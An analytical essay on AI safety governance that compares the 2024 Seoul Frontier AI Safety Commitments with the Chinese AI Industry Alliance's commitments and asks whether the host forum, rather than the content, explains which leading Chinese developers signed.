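# Chinese-hosted and neutral forums for AI safety commitments

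## Background: who is asked to commit, to what, and by whom

Since 2023, governments and industry bodies have asked the companies that build the most capable AI models to make public promises about safety. The number of Chinese companies that agreed has varied widely. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul ("the Seoul commitments"). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese company, the start-up Zhipu. Seven months later, the China AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, published a similar set of promises, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which 17 Chinese companies signed. Zhipu was the only one of the 17 that had also signed in Seoul.

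Chinese companies seem to have been invited to join the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer also found the Chinese commitments so similar to the Seoul ones, in places word for word, that he took the Seoul text to be their direct inspiration.

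Comparing one Chinese signatory in Seoul with 17 at home exaggerates the contrast, because the 17 include two state telecoms groups, a maker of security software and other firms far from the front of model development. A fairer comparison uses the nine leading Chinese developers identified by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in a review covered by China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Of those nine, one signed in Seoul and seven signed at home, including ByteDance through its cloud arm. The Seoul count rose to two in February 2025, when MiniMax joined along with 01.AI, a smaller Chinese firm outside the nine (MLex, 2025). The remaining difference is still large and needs explaining.

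### What a voluntary commitment is

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise about testing, disclosure or restraint that a company makes without being legally required to. A company can make one alone or sign a shared text that others have drafted. Breaking the commitment carries no penalty in itself beyond embarrassment.

Most such texts cover the same ground as the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its signatories promise to test their models, including by "red-teaming", in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. They also promise to report publicly what their models can and cannot do, and to secure unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. Finally, each company promises to set thresholds in advance, stating what level of severe risk it would find intolerable and what it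 will do if a model reaches that level. In the extreme case, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The promise on thresholds could cost a company the most, since keeping it may mean shelving a finished product.

Singer argues that promises nobody can enforce are still useful because they set a minimum standard while governments fail to agree on anything firmer. Several people whom the British government quoted at the launch said much the same, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who added that regulation would have to follow. In China, regulation has followed at least once. Singer traces the country's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to recommendations and an industry pledge that the same AI Industry Alliance produced in 2019 and 2020.

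Chinese developers also face binding rules. Under measures from July 2023, they must register public chatbots and image generators with the government, and regulators test each model before launch. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, counted 302 systems registered by the end of 2024. But the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators were still concerned mainly with content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. So a Chinese company that promises to test whether its models help with weapons, for example, is promising more than registration requires.

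### What is missing when Chinese developers stay out

The gap matters because Chinese models are months rather than years behind American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that a publicly available American model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model trailed by 177 days. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months during 2026.

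Dangerous abilities will therefore appear first in American models, where the Seoul commitments already apply, but the lead is only a few months, and models are harder to control once their weights are public. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests and cut off abusers, but it can do neither after it publishes the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, acknowledges this limit in its December 2026 risk policy. Because the safeguards on its servers do not carry over to published weights, the company now plans to test models without those safeguards before any open release.

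Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues from a hawkish American position that observers should watch what a Chinese system can already do rather than the size of the lag. One can accept that point without sharing his view of Beijing. Competition is also a problem, because a developer that holds back a risky model loses customers to one that made no promise to do so. The developer knows this when it decides how strictly to interpret its own thresholds.

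### The developers

Remler counts seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. SemiAnalysis adds ByteDance and StepFun. Four of the nine (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) are internet conglomerates, and the other five specialize in developing models.

The two groups overlap through ownership. Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in MiniMax and Zhipu, and Alibaba has also invested in Moonshot. Seven signatures on a Chinese document may therefore represent fewer than seven independent decisions.

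Of the nine companies, only Moonshot and StepFun were missing from the first list of Chinese signatories. Neither joined the Seoul list in its first two rounds either. Their absence from both lists complicates any simple claim that Chinese companies commit more readily in Chinese-hosted forums, especially since one of them now makes the strongest open-weight model in the world.

### The bodies between the firms and the state

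Three organisations stand behind the Chinese commitments. At the top is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Below it sits the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry. Then comes the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body that published the commitments, which works under MIIT's guidance. CAICT and AIIA are hard to tell apart at the top. CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to the notice that CAICT issued with CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the revised version of the commitments. (CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute.)

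Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes CAICT as central to national standard-setting, safety evaluation and corporate commitments. The newsletter ChinAI reports that companies can register for CAICT's 2026 round of safety assessments. A developer that signs a CAICT text will therefore deal with the organisation again, possibly as its examiner. A different state body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, handles the compulsory registration of chatbots.

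Remler writes that any Chinese company can function as an instrument of state power, which suggests that a promise made to such a body is hardly voluntary. Singer makes the milder claim that MIIT's backing gives the promises weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually stay close to government priorities. Neither shows that anybody forced a company to sign, and the absence of Moonshot and StepFun is weak evidence that nobody did.

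Pledges of this kind are also routine in China. In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on personal data and AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf), with Baidu among the participants (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026). In November CAICT led 20 founding organisations, including Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, in another convention on agents (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026). For large Chinese technology companies, signing a foreign government's pledge is less routine than signing a domestic one, which may explain some of the difference between the two lists of 2024.

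### The summits

The Seoul meeting, which Britain and South Korea ran in May 2024, was the second in a series. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration there, a statement by governments that many risks from AI are international and call for cooperation. France held the third meeting in Paris in February 2025, the deadline for the Seoul signatories to publish their safety frameworks.

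China signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before the Seoul summit, which rules out the simplest version of the forum argument, that Beijing will reject any text from a Western host. But such a declaration commits a government to very little and does not bind companies.

### Western-led, Chinese-hosted and neutral venues

A venue is Western-led if the United States, Britain or their allies convene it. It is Chinese-hosted if a Chinese body does, as with AIIA's commitments or the World AI Conference (WAIC), which takes place in Shanghai each July with government backing. It is neutral if the United Nations, a third country or both sides jointly convene it. The label depends on who convenes the meeting and drafts the text, not on who attends, so Seoul counts as Western-led even though Zhipu was there.

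Whether a forum is neutral depends on who is judging. South Korea might count as a third country, but it is an American ally and co-hosted its summit with Britain. Chinese leaders regularly name the United Nations as the proper place for AI governance. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, collects several such statements and interprets them as willingness to cooperate. Remler sees the same preference as a campaign to move the subject to a forum where Beijing can assemble a coalition of developing countries and shut out non-governmental organisations. Few people in Washington would call the World AI Cooperation Organization neutral. Governments founded it in July 2026 and it is intergovernmental in form, but its seat is in Shanghai, and Asia Society found no major Western democracy among its 29 founding signatories.

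Some venues come closer to being neutral. In May 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which Concordia AI discusses in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the two companies were due to brief the Council that September, at the same meeting as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Western power, France, still held the chair.

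### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that leading Chinese developers stayed out of the Seoul commitments largely because of how they were asked to join, and that more of them would accept much the same duties if asked differently.

If the choice of forum matters, the same text should draw more Chinese signatures from a Chinese or neutral host than from a Western one. The source of a proposal may affect how people in China receive it. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the state-run Global Times (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026) attributed the call to a wish to keep their dominance of the market. But a newspaper's suspicion is weak evidence about what a company will sign, and MiniMax and 01.AI eventually signed the Seoul text even though its Western sponsors hadn't changed.

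A symmetric obligation is a duty that applies to American and Chinese firms on the same terms, whether in wording, practical burden or enforcement. The Seoul commitments are already symmetric in wording, since every signatory accepts the same text and any role it gives to government belongs to the company's own government. Any complaint would therefore have to be about burden. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that Beijing at first responded coolly to American proposals for safety talks, partly out of anger at export controls. Asia Society's account of WAIC 2026 includes the argument that limits on computing power leave laboratories with less of it for testing, so an identical duty weighs more on the firm with fewer chips.

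The last part is face-saving design, meaning wording or procedure that lets a party accept an obligation without appearing to yield to a rival. This fits a habit Singer describes, in which China launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political vocabulary, shortly before joining the international one. For example, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

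The Chinese commitments of December 2024 had a different host, author and vocabulary from the Seoul text, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered to the companies that signed. The Chinese text also left out the promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous, and some of the 17 signatories may have preferred a less demanding commitment. Companies may also have signed for state favour, market access or prestige. These motives are easy to mistake for a preference about the host, author or vocabulary, since a company that signs to please its ministry looks the same from outside as one that signs because it trusts the host.

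## The Seoul and Chinese commitments compared

If the hypothesis is right about how much the forum matters, Chinese developers should sign commitments at home that they decline to sign abroad. The two 2024 commitments come closest to testing this, because both sets of organisers sought Chinese signatures within seven months of each other. The test is rough because the texts differ in substance as well as origin.

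### Who signed, and when

The 16 original Seoul signatories included non-Western companies. Nine were American, and the rest came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Singer warns against assuming that other Chinese companies stayed away for lack of interest, but he does not record which ones the organisers approached or how they replied. This is probably the most important fact missing from the comparison, because a company that read the text and objected to it is a different case from one that liked it but could not get a ministry's approval in time.

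Four companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK and South Korean governments' web page for the commitments shows no later update, so the list has stood at 20 companies, three of them Chinese, for 22 months.

All three also signed the Chinese commitments, and no Chinese company has signed only the Seoul text. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an English copy of the Chinese text in the AGORA database of AI policies, translates the companies' legal names literally, which makes the signatories hard to recognize. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments two months later, whereas Zhipu signed the Seoul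 commitments first.

Five leading developers have signed only at home: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Those five are what the hypothesis has to explain.

### The texts side by side

Some of the operative duties in the Seoul and Chinese commitments are the same or nearly so, but others differ, which complicates the comparison.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
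|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By expert testers, before each release or update |
| Safety organisation | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | A designated leader and specialized teams |
| Transparency | Capabilities, limits and unsuitable uses; a public safety framework by February 2025 | Capabilities, fields of use, limits and risks; safety measures |
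| Data security | No clause | Data poisoning, encryption, access controls, privacy |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased weights; incentives for outsiders to report flaws | Penetration tests, monitoring, incident response |
| Open source | No clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| AI-generated content | Ways for users to recognize it | No clause |
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own and explains them | Risk "baselines" |
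| Halting a model | Required if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No clause |

The Seoul and Chinese commitments match most closely on organisation. Both require a company to give people inside it responsibility for safety, though only the Seoul signatories promise those people "sufficient resources".

Singer counts red-teaming as another match, but the term's appearance in the Chinese text is weak evidence of borrowing from Seoul in particular. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) already included a promise of "internal and external red-teaming" eight months before Seoul. The commitments also differ in what companies test for. The White House text mentioned biological and cyber threats, and Seoul signatories test for "severe and novel threats". For large models, the Chinese signatories promise to concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making,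 and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, all of which a company could do without checking whether its model helps somebody build a weapon.

The Chinese text doesn't mention outside testers, whereas Seoul signatories undertake to consider results from independent evaluators and governments where appropriate. The signatories also undertake to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, while the Chinese duty to test begins before release.

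The transparency commitments in both texts would give users much the same information about a model. The Seoul signatories also promise to explain how they carry out the commitments and what part outsiders play in checking them. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal trade secrets, but they should still share those details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The Chinese signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders" in their preamble but set out no procedure for it.

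Both texts cover security, but they address different threats. The Seoul drafters were worried about theft of a powerful model, so their signatories commit to guarding unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff. The Chinese text has no clause on weights, but it has long clauses on poisoned training data, leaks of users' files and attacks on the machines that run a service. Singer judges it the more comprehensive text on data and infrastructure, and only it mentions open source, where Chinese developers are strongest. The Chinese text is therefore more than a weaker copy of the Seoul one, although "appropriate" measures could mean almost anything.

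The difference in scope may also have mattered. The Seoul text applies only to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, that excludes a company whose best model is some months behind. In May 2024, this could have given a Chinese developer a reason to consider the commitments irrelevant to it. It could equally have been a reason to sign, since the duties would not have applied yet.

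### Thresholds

Under the Seoul commitments, once a company has set its threshold, it promises to explain how it chose that level and give examples of situations that would cross it. It then monitors how close its models come to the threshold and describes the safeguards that will keep them below it. If a model reaches the threshold anyway, the company promises to continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that safeguards bring the remaining risk back down, and to stop if no safeguard can do so.

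Under this commitment, each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it. It may revise its approach as long as it publishes its reasons. A developer could set the threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, but it would have to do so in public, where critics could compare it with its rivals' thresholds.

The nearest Chinese equivalent is part of a sentence in the first commitment, where companies promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline normally means a minimum standard for a product. The signatories do not promise to publish their baselines, and the text contains no rule for a model that falls short.

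Suppose a developer finds, shortly before launch, that its new model gives real help to people trying to make a pathogen and that no safeguard reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory has promised to withhold the model if this risk crosses the company's threshold. A company that has signed only the Chinese text could launch the model and still keep its promises, which are to test the model, have procedures for dealing with risks, and tell the public about potential risks in the documentation.

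Singer suggests that the omission of thresholds reflects government priorities. Beijing was counting on AI to boost the economy and wanted to show, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, that it would not overregulate AI. If he is right, the drafters left thresholds out because of these priorities, and most of the developers that signed never had to decide whether to accept them.

The UK government publicized the halting promise near the top of its press release, which said that companies "including from China and the UAE" had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Any Chinese company that joined later would have been publicly associated with that promise. A company might dislike this because of the promise itself or because of who announced it, and outsiders could not tell which.

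DeepSeek, one of the five, has since accepted something similar without a host. Its risk policy of December 2026, which Liu describes, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, the company assigns an unreleased model to one of three tiers. An L1 model is weaker than the best open-weight model available. An L2 model equals or beats that model but falls short of the most advanced closed models, and an L3 model equals or beats those as well. DeepSeek will publish the weights of an L3 model only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and a red line. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release.

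This comes close to the Seoul duty on deployment, although the rules Liu reports cover releasing models, not developing them. It shows that DeepSeek has no lasting objection to such promises, but not that it would have made one in May 2024, when its models were much weaker. The policy's four risk areas are also the four that the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out, so European law may have influenced the policy more than either set of commitments did.

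### The 2025 Framework

CAICT brought out a revised version of the Chinese commitments, the 2025 Framework, at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the first five commitments unchanged. (The English version now has "security and safety" where it used to have "safety", but both phrases translate the same Chinese word, *anquan*.)

The sixth commitment was originally mainly about research into frontier risks. In the new version, companies also commit to assessing how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to preventing such abuse in high-risk scenarios. Concordia AI points out that the drafters did not define these risks and that they removed the earlier mention of agents and "embodied intelligence" (AI in robots and other machines). They also removed a phrase about "uncontrollable elements", which was the first text's closest reference to loss of control. The revision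 is therefore stronger on misuse and, if anything, weaker on loss of control. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, was more specific about the risks at the same event, where he publicly warned that advanced AI could contribute to the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

The seventh commitment is new. Signatories promise to take part in international dialogues on AI safety and to share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that don't.

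CAICT published the Framework in Chinese and English. Its announcement, which the Chinese security news site Secrss republished, shows that the two versions differ slightly. In the Chinese preamble, pledges of self-discipline are a key to winning society's trust, while in the English they help to win the trust of "the international community". The first commitment's "realistic" baselines are, in Chinese, baselines that suit actual needs, which gives a company even more discretion. CAICT seems to have tailored the English version to foreign readers.

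The number of signatories rose from 17 to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is among the nine leading developers, so the number of leading developers that had signed stayed at seven. Moonshot and StepFun still had not signed, although a StepFun co-founder, Zhu Yibo, signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts in Shanghai that same week calling for verifiable global red lines. Some later accounts still give the older total of 17, including a February 2026 China Daily report on an international expert review of AI safety.

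### Was DeepSeek absent in 2025?

The revision changed the content slightly and kept the same host, so it might have tested whether content affects companies' willingness to sign. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from this second round. If DeepSeek had declined a slightly stronger text from a Chinese host, that would be evidence that content matters even when the host is Chinese. The opposing account is that the 2025 text only set out AIIA's follow-up work, and that nobody had yet asked companies to sign it.

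CAICT's announcement is strong evidence against AI Frontiers' account. Members of CnAISDA launched the Framework, and Yu presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The announcement names no companies among the presenters. CAICT also promises to work with "the signing enterprises" to put the Framework into practice, which suggests that companies had already signed. Wang (2025), in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, gives the same account four days after the launch and also lists no companies.

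The website that CAICT and AIIA set up for the commitments suggests the same conclusion. Concordia AI found that it lists the five newcomers alongside the original 17, which include DeepSeek. The site's examples of good practice also relate to six commitments, the number in the 2024 text, not seven.

DeepSeek was no more absent than any other company. The opposing account also goes too far, because the Framework is a full set of first-person promises and does not read like a work plan. It remains unclear whether the 22 companies consider themselves bound by the seventh commitment and the new part of the sixth. CAICT appears to assume that they do, but its announcement does not show that any of them agreed. The revision therefore cannot show whether developers would accept the stronger wording, since none visibly accepted or refused it.

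### Later pledges from the same hosts

AIIA has since led commitments on agent safety, which 13 Chinese companies signed in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. AIIA was working on the subject before the agent software OpenClaw spread through China and prompted a series of official warnings, so the commitments were probably not a hurried response to it.

Signing did fit what the ministry wanted. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*, an account by a European office that follows Chinese standards, reports that the MIIT official Gan Xiaobin used the alliance's meeting on 3 February to call for stronger self-regulation by industry. Yu made self-discipline one of the alliance's five priorities for the year. The account also puts AIIA's membership at 1,439 organisations. Most of them presumably build no large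 models, but so few signatures, whether 13 or 22, suggest that members do not sign automatically.

The two agent pacts of July and November 2026 have little to do with severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews, the November convention's eight measures include interoperability between different developers' systems and faster adoption in manufacturing, as well as security and user protection. TechNode reports that the July pact on personal data had 31 first signatories, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud arm. Such turnouts count in favour of the host, or of whoever backs it. But none of these pledges is known to oblige a company to shelve a finished product, so they can't show what would happen if a pledge did.

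### Four changes at once

The Chinese commitments of December 2024 differ from the Seoul commitments of May 2024 in their host, content and degree of state backing.

| Host | Text with thresholds | Text without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Western-led | 1 of 9 leading developers in May 2024, 2 of 9 since February 2025 | No case among these texts |
| Chinese | No case among these texts | 7 of 9 |

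Write *p* for the share of the nine that would sign a given text from a given host. The observed gap at launch is 7/9 minus 1/9, or six companies. Leaving date and state backing aside for a moment, that gap is the sum of two effects:

*p*(Chinese host, no thresholds) − *p*(Western host, thresholds) = [*p*(Chinese host, no thresholds) − *p*(Western host, no thresholds)] + [*p*(Western host, no thresholds) − *p*(Western host, thresholds)]

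The first bracket is how much a Chinese host, rather than a Western one, raises the share that signs an undemanding text. The second is how much dropping the thresholds raises the share that signs under a Western host. Both depend on the share that would sign an undemanding text from a Western host, which neither list from 2024 shows. If that share were 1/9, the host would account for the whole gap, and if it were 7/9, the content would. The lists give no evidence for one figure over the other.

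Timing is easier to examine. The Seoul text and its hosts stayed the same between May 2024 and February 2025, so something else must have led two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, to join. The Chinese commitments may have made such promises respectable at home, which would fit Singer's observation that China tends to launch its own version of an idea before joining the international one. The approaching Paris summit may also have made signing more attractive. In January 2025, Singer hoped the summit would bring in more Chinese companies. Two did join, but neither was among the five that matter most.

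The February signatures may also reflect little commitment. The two companies joined three days before their safety frameworks were due. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American evaluation group METR, later included both of them, and Zhipu, among the signatories that had published no framework. A company that signs so close to a deadline with nothing to publish has probably not thought much about thresholds, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it would accept them in earnest.

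In China, the same organisations hosted the commitments and provided state backing, so the effects of the two are almost impossible to separate. According to CAICT's announcement of the 2025 Framework, foreign guests at WAIC praised China's work in "actively promoting" (积极推动) voluntary safety commitments among leading AI companies. A company that signs after such encouragement might have signed the Seoul text just as readily if the ministry had encouraged that instead.

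### Zhipu and the companies that followed it

Zhipu is the best single piece of evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. It accepted thresholds from a Western-led host seven months before the Chinese commitments existed, so neither the host nor the content made it impossible for a Chinese company to sign. If Beijing generally objected to Chinese companies signing, it did not enforce that objection.

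But Zhipu may be unusual. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight leading developers, and Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is the only corporate leader from any of them who signed. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud signed. Zhang's signature suggests that Zhipu is a poor guide to what Tencent or Baidu would do.

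MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, which makes the exception harder to dismiss. They did so a few weeks after the US government put Zhipu on a trade blacklist, which gave Chinese companies new reason to doubt that signing Western texts would earn them goodwill. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both Zhipu and MiniMax and evidently did not stop either from signing, but they never signed themselves.

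All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text are start-ups, while four of the five holdouts are internet conglomerates. Perhaps start-ups gain more from appearing next to OpenAI and Google, and conglomerates have more business that depends on official goodwill in China. If so, the type of company matters as well as the host, and the same Western text could keep attracting small Chinese developers but not large ones. DeepSeek, a start-up that signed only the Chinese commitments, does not fit this explanation.

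### What would separate the causes

A Chinese text with thresholds would be the most informative development. AIIA could add the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model to its next revision and ask each company to sign again by name. If all seven leading developers signed, the content is very unlikely to have kept five of them off the Seoul list. If several declined, the content would look like the main obstacle, and moving the same duties to Shanghai would achieve little.

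The opposite test would be for a Western-led forum to offer the six Chinese commitments word for word. If companies that had already signed them at home refused, that would be strong evidence that the host matters, or at least that companies want official approval before they sign anything abroad.

An announcement by MIIT that it had no objection to companies joining the existing Seoul list could test the effect of official approval separately. Because the host and the text would be unchanged, a run of new signatures would suggest that the companies had been waiting for permission. A Chinese host with no ministry behind it, such as a university, would test whether companies would sign without official approval.

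Much of this might be unnecessary if the people who approached Chinese companies in 2024 described the answers they got. Those answers could show whether a company objected to the content, for example by asking for changes to the clause on halting, or passed the invitation to its ministry and heard nothing more, in which case different wording would not have solved the problem.

Any new signatures, though, would come after two years in which Chinese models became far more capable and at least one developer wrote its own red lines. The cleanest way to avoid this difference in timing would be to offer the same nine companies matched texts in a Western-led and a Chinese-hosted forum in the same month, and see which they sign.

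## How the choice of host changes who will sign

The 2024 signatory lists cannot show how far the host, rather than the content, kept five leading Chinese developers out of the Seoul commitments. They also leave open the more basic question of why a company would care who convenes a commitment, since a red-teaming exercise takes the same resources whoever asks for it.

### The decision to sign

Suppose that a developer signs a commitment when

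*B* > *D* + *P*

Here *B* is the benefit the company expects from signing, *D* is the expected cost of carrying out the duties, and *P* is the political cost of signing a text from that host. All three are the company's own guesses, in the same unit, such as profit. Probably no company does this sum on paper, but writing it down shows where the host can affect the decision.

The cost of the duties, *D*, depends mostly on the text of the commitment. Part of it, *c*, is routine, such as testers' wages and the work of writing a safety framework. The rest arises only if the company has to withhold a finished model to keep its promise. If *q* is the chance of that happening and *L* is the profit the company would lose, then *D* = *c* + *qL*. For a Seoul signatory, *q* is above zero because of the halting clause. The Chinese commitments have no such clause, so *D* is little more than *c* for their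 signatories.

The host affects *D* indirectly because the host usually decides who writes the text. A company that helps draft it can ask for a vague word like "appropriate" in a clause that would otherwise be expensive to comply with. It is unclear how much say Chinese developers had in either text.

*P* covers whatever makes one host more awkward than another. The largest part would be a government's refusal to let a company sign. No known rule requires a Chinese developer to get approval before it signs a foreign pledge, and Zhipu signed in Seoul without visible trouble. But if a ministry did object, no benefit would outweigh *P*. Companies may also hold back without being told to. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes officials' speeches there as guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following. A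 company that has to guess what its ministry wants will find a domestic pledge safer.

The Chinese state also now owns part of DeepSeek, and central and local governments are seeking stakes in other start-ups, Asia Society reports. Start-ups that plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership can count against them there. DeepSeek's *P* for a Western-led text may therefore be higher now than in 2024.

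Signing can benefit a company both abroad and at home. Asia Society found that text models earn little in China, so developers increasingly depend on revenue from abroad. These developers gain from reassuring foreign buyers, who are likely to give more weight to a text from governments they know. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University argues in Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026) that China's biggest structural disadvantage is a lack of trust from countries in the Global North. Signing a document from a Chinese ministry's think tank probably does little to change that, so a Western host has the advantage in reassuring foreign buyers.

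For a Chinese company signing at home, *B* includes goodwill from MIIT and possibly some influence over later versions of the text. CAICT revised its text after seven months, while the British and South Korean governments have published no revision of theirs. CAICT also deals with many signatories in other roles. A company that wants to shape the next version therefore has more to gain from signing in China, although it is unclear how much CAICT consulted the signatories in 2025.

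If *B* and *D* are the same under two hosts, the choice of host changes a company's decision only when its margin, *B* − *D*, lies between the political harm of signing under one host and under the other. In an invented example, signing does a Chinese company political harm of 1 at home and 6 abroad. A company with a margin of 8 signs both texts, one with a margin of 3 signs only at home, and one with a margin of −2 signs neither. Zhipu's behaviour fits the first case, Alibaba's the second and Moonshot's the third, though other explanations fit all three.

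The host matters most when a text imposes moderate duties. If the duties are trivial, most states have much more reason to sign than to refuse, so the host hardly matters. This may be why Beijing was willing to sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. Severe duties give most states more reason to refuse, and no host can change that. So seven signatures on a light text in China do not show how many states would sign a text with a halting clause there.

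### What theories of forum choice predict

Political scientists have studied similar choices for decades, though mostly choices made by governments. "Forum shopping" means choosing among several bodies that could all handle the same matter. In trade, for example, a country that belongs to a regional agreement can often bring a complaint either under that agreement or at the World Trade Organization. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that the country considers where the ruling will be useful later as well as where it is most likely to win. Some complainants want a precedent that covers all their trading partners, and others want one that covers only a few. Still others prefer no precedent, because other countries could use it against them.

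A signature on a safety commitment is a little like such a precedent. A company that signs in Seoul gives foreign governments, customers and critics a standard to hold it to, whereas the main audience for a signature given only at home is Chinese. Busch's argument implies that companies that want foreign trust would sign abroad, those that fear foreign criticism would sign only at home, and those that want no precedent would sign nothing. That roughly matches the three patterns among the nine leading developers, but the argument could fit almost any pattern unless somebody measures the companies' motives separately. It also transfers poorly to safety commitments, because Busch's complainants choose where to file while developers mostly respond to invitations, and because no tribunal will apply a voluntary promise to the next case.

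A company or government that dislikes every available forum can help build another. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes how coalitions that cannot change an institution from within use a different one to challenge it. This is "regime shifting" if the other forum already exists and "competitive regime creation" if the coalition sets up a new one. Either way, the coalition needs an alternative that would serve its interests. If its threat to leave is credible and nobody can block reform, the old institution should adapt. A rival forum becomes likely if the threat is not believable or a powerful member vetoes the change.

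Their account of patent law shows how companies can influence the choice of forum. In the late 1970s American companies wanted stronger international protection for their patents. They first tried the World Intellectual Property Organization, where every country has one vote, but developing countries resisted. The companies then persuaded the US and other rich countries to move the subject into world trade talks, where a country that rejected the patent rules risked losing the benefits of the whole trade agreement. The resulting 1994 treaty was almost identical to a draft that the secretariat had presented as take-it-or-leave-it.

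For AI, this suggests that Chinese developers or officials who disliked the Seoul thresholds and could not remove them would write an alternative without them. AIIA published one in December 2024, but it fits the theory badly in other respects. Morse and Keohane write about conflict between multilateral institutions, whereas AIIA is a domestic body. Its text omits duties found in the Seoul text but contradicts none of them, which is why three companies could sign both. Under the theory, one would also expect the Seoul sponsors to make some accommodation once the alternative existed, but they have published no change to their text, perhaps because nobody asked for one.

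WAICO is a better example of competitive regime creation. It grew from 29 signatories to 38 within about a month, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). But its programme mainly covers infrastructure and training for developing countries, so for now it hardly competes with the Seoul commitments.

The patent case also shows a weakness in reasoning from how states behave to how firms behave. American companies sought a friendlier forum and got their government to support the move. In China the influence may run the other way, with companies signing a pledge because the ministry wants one.

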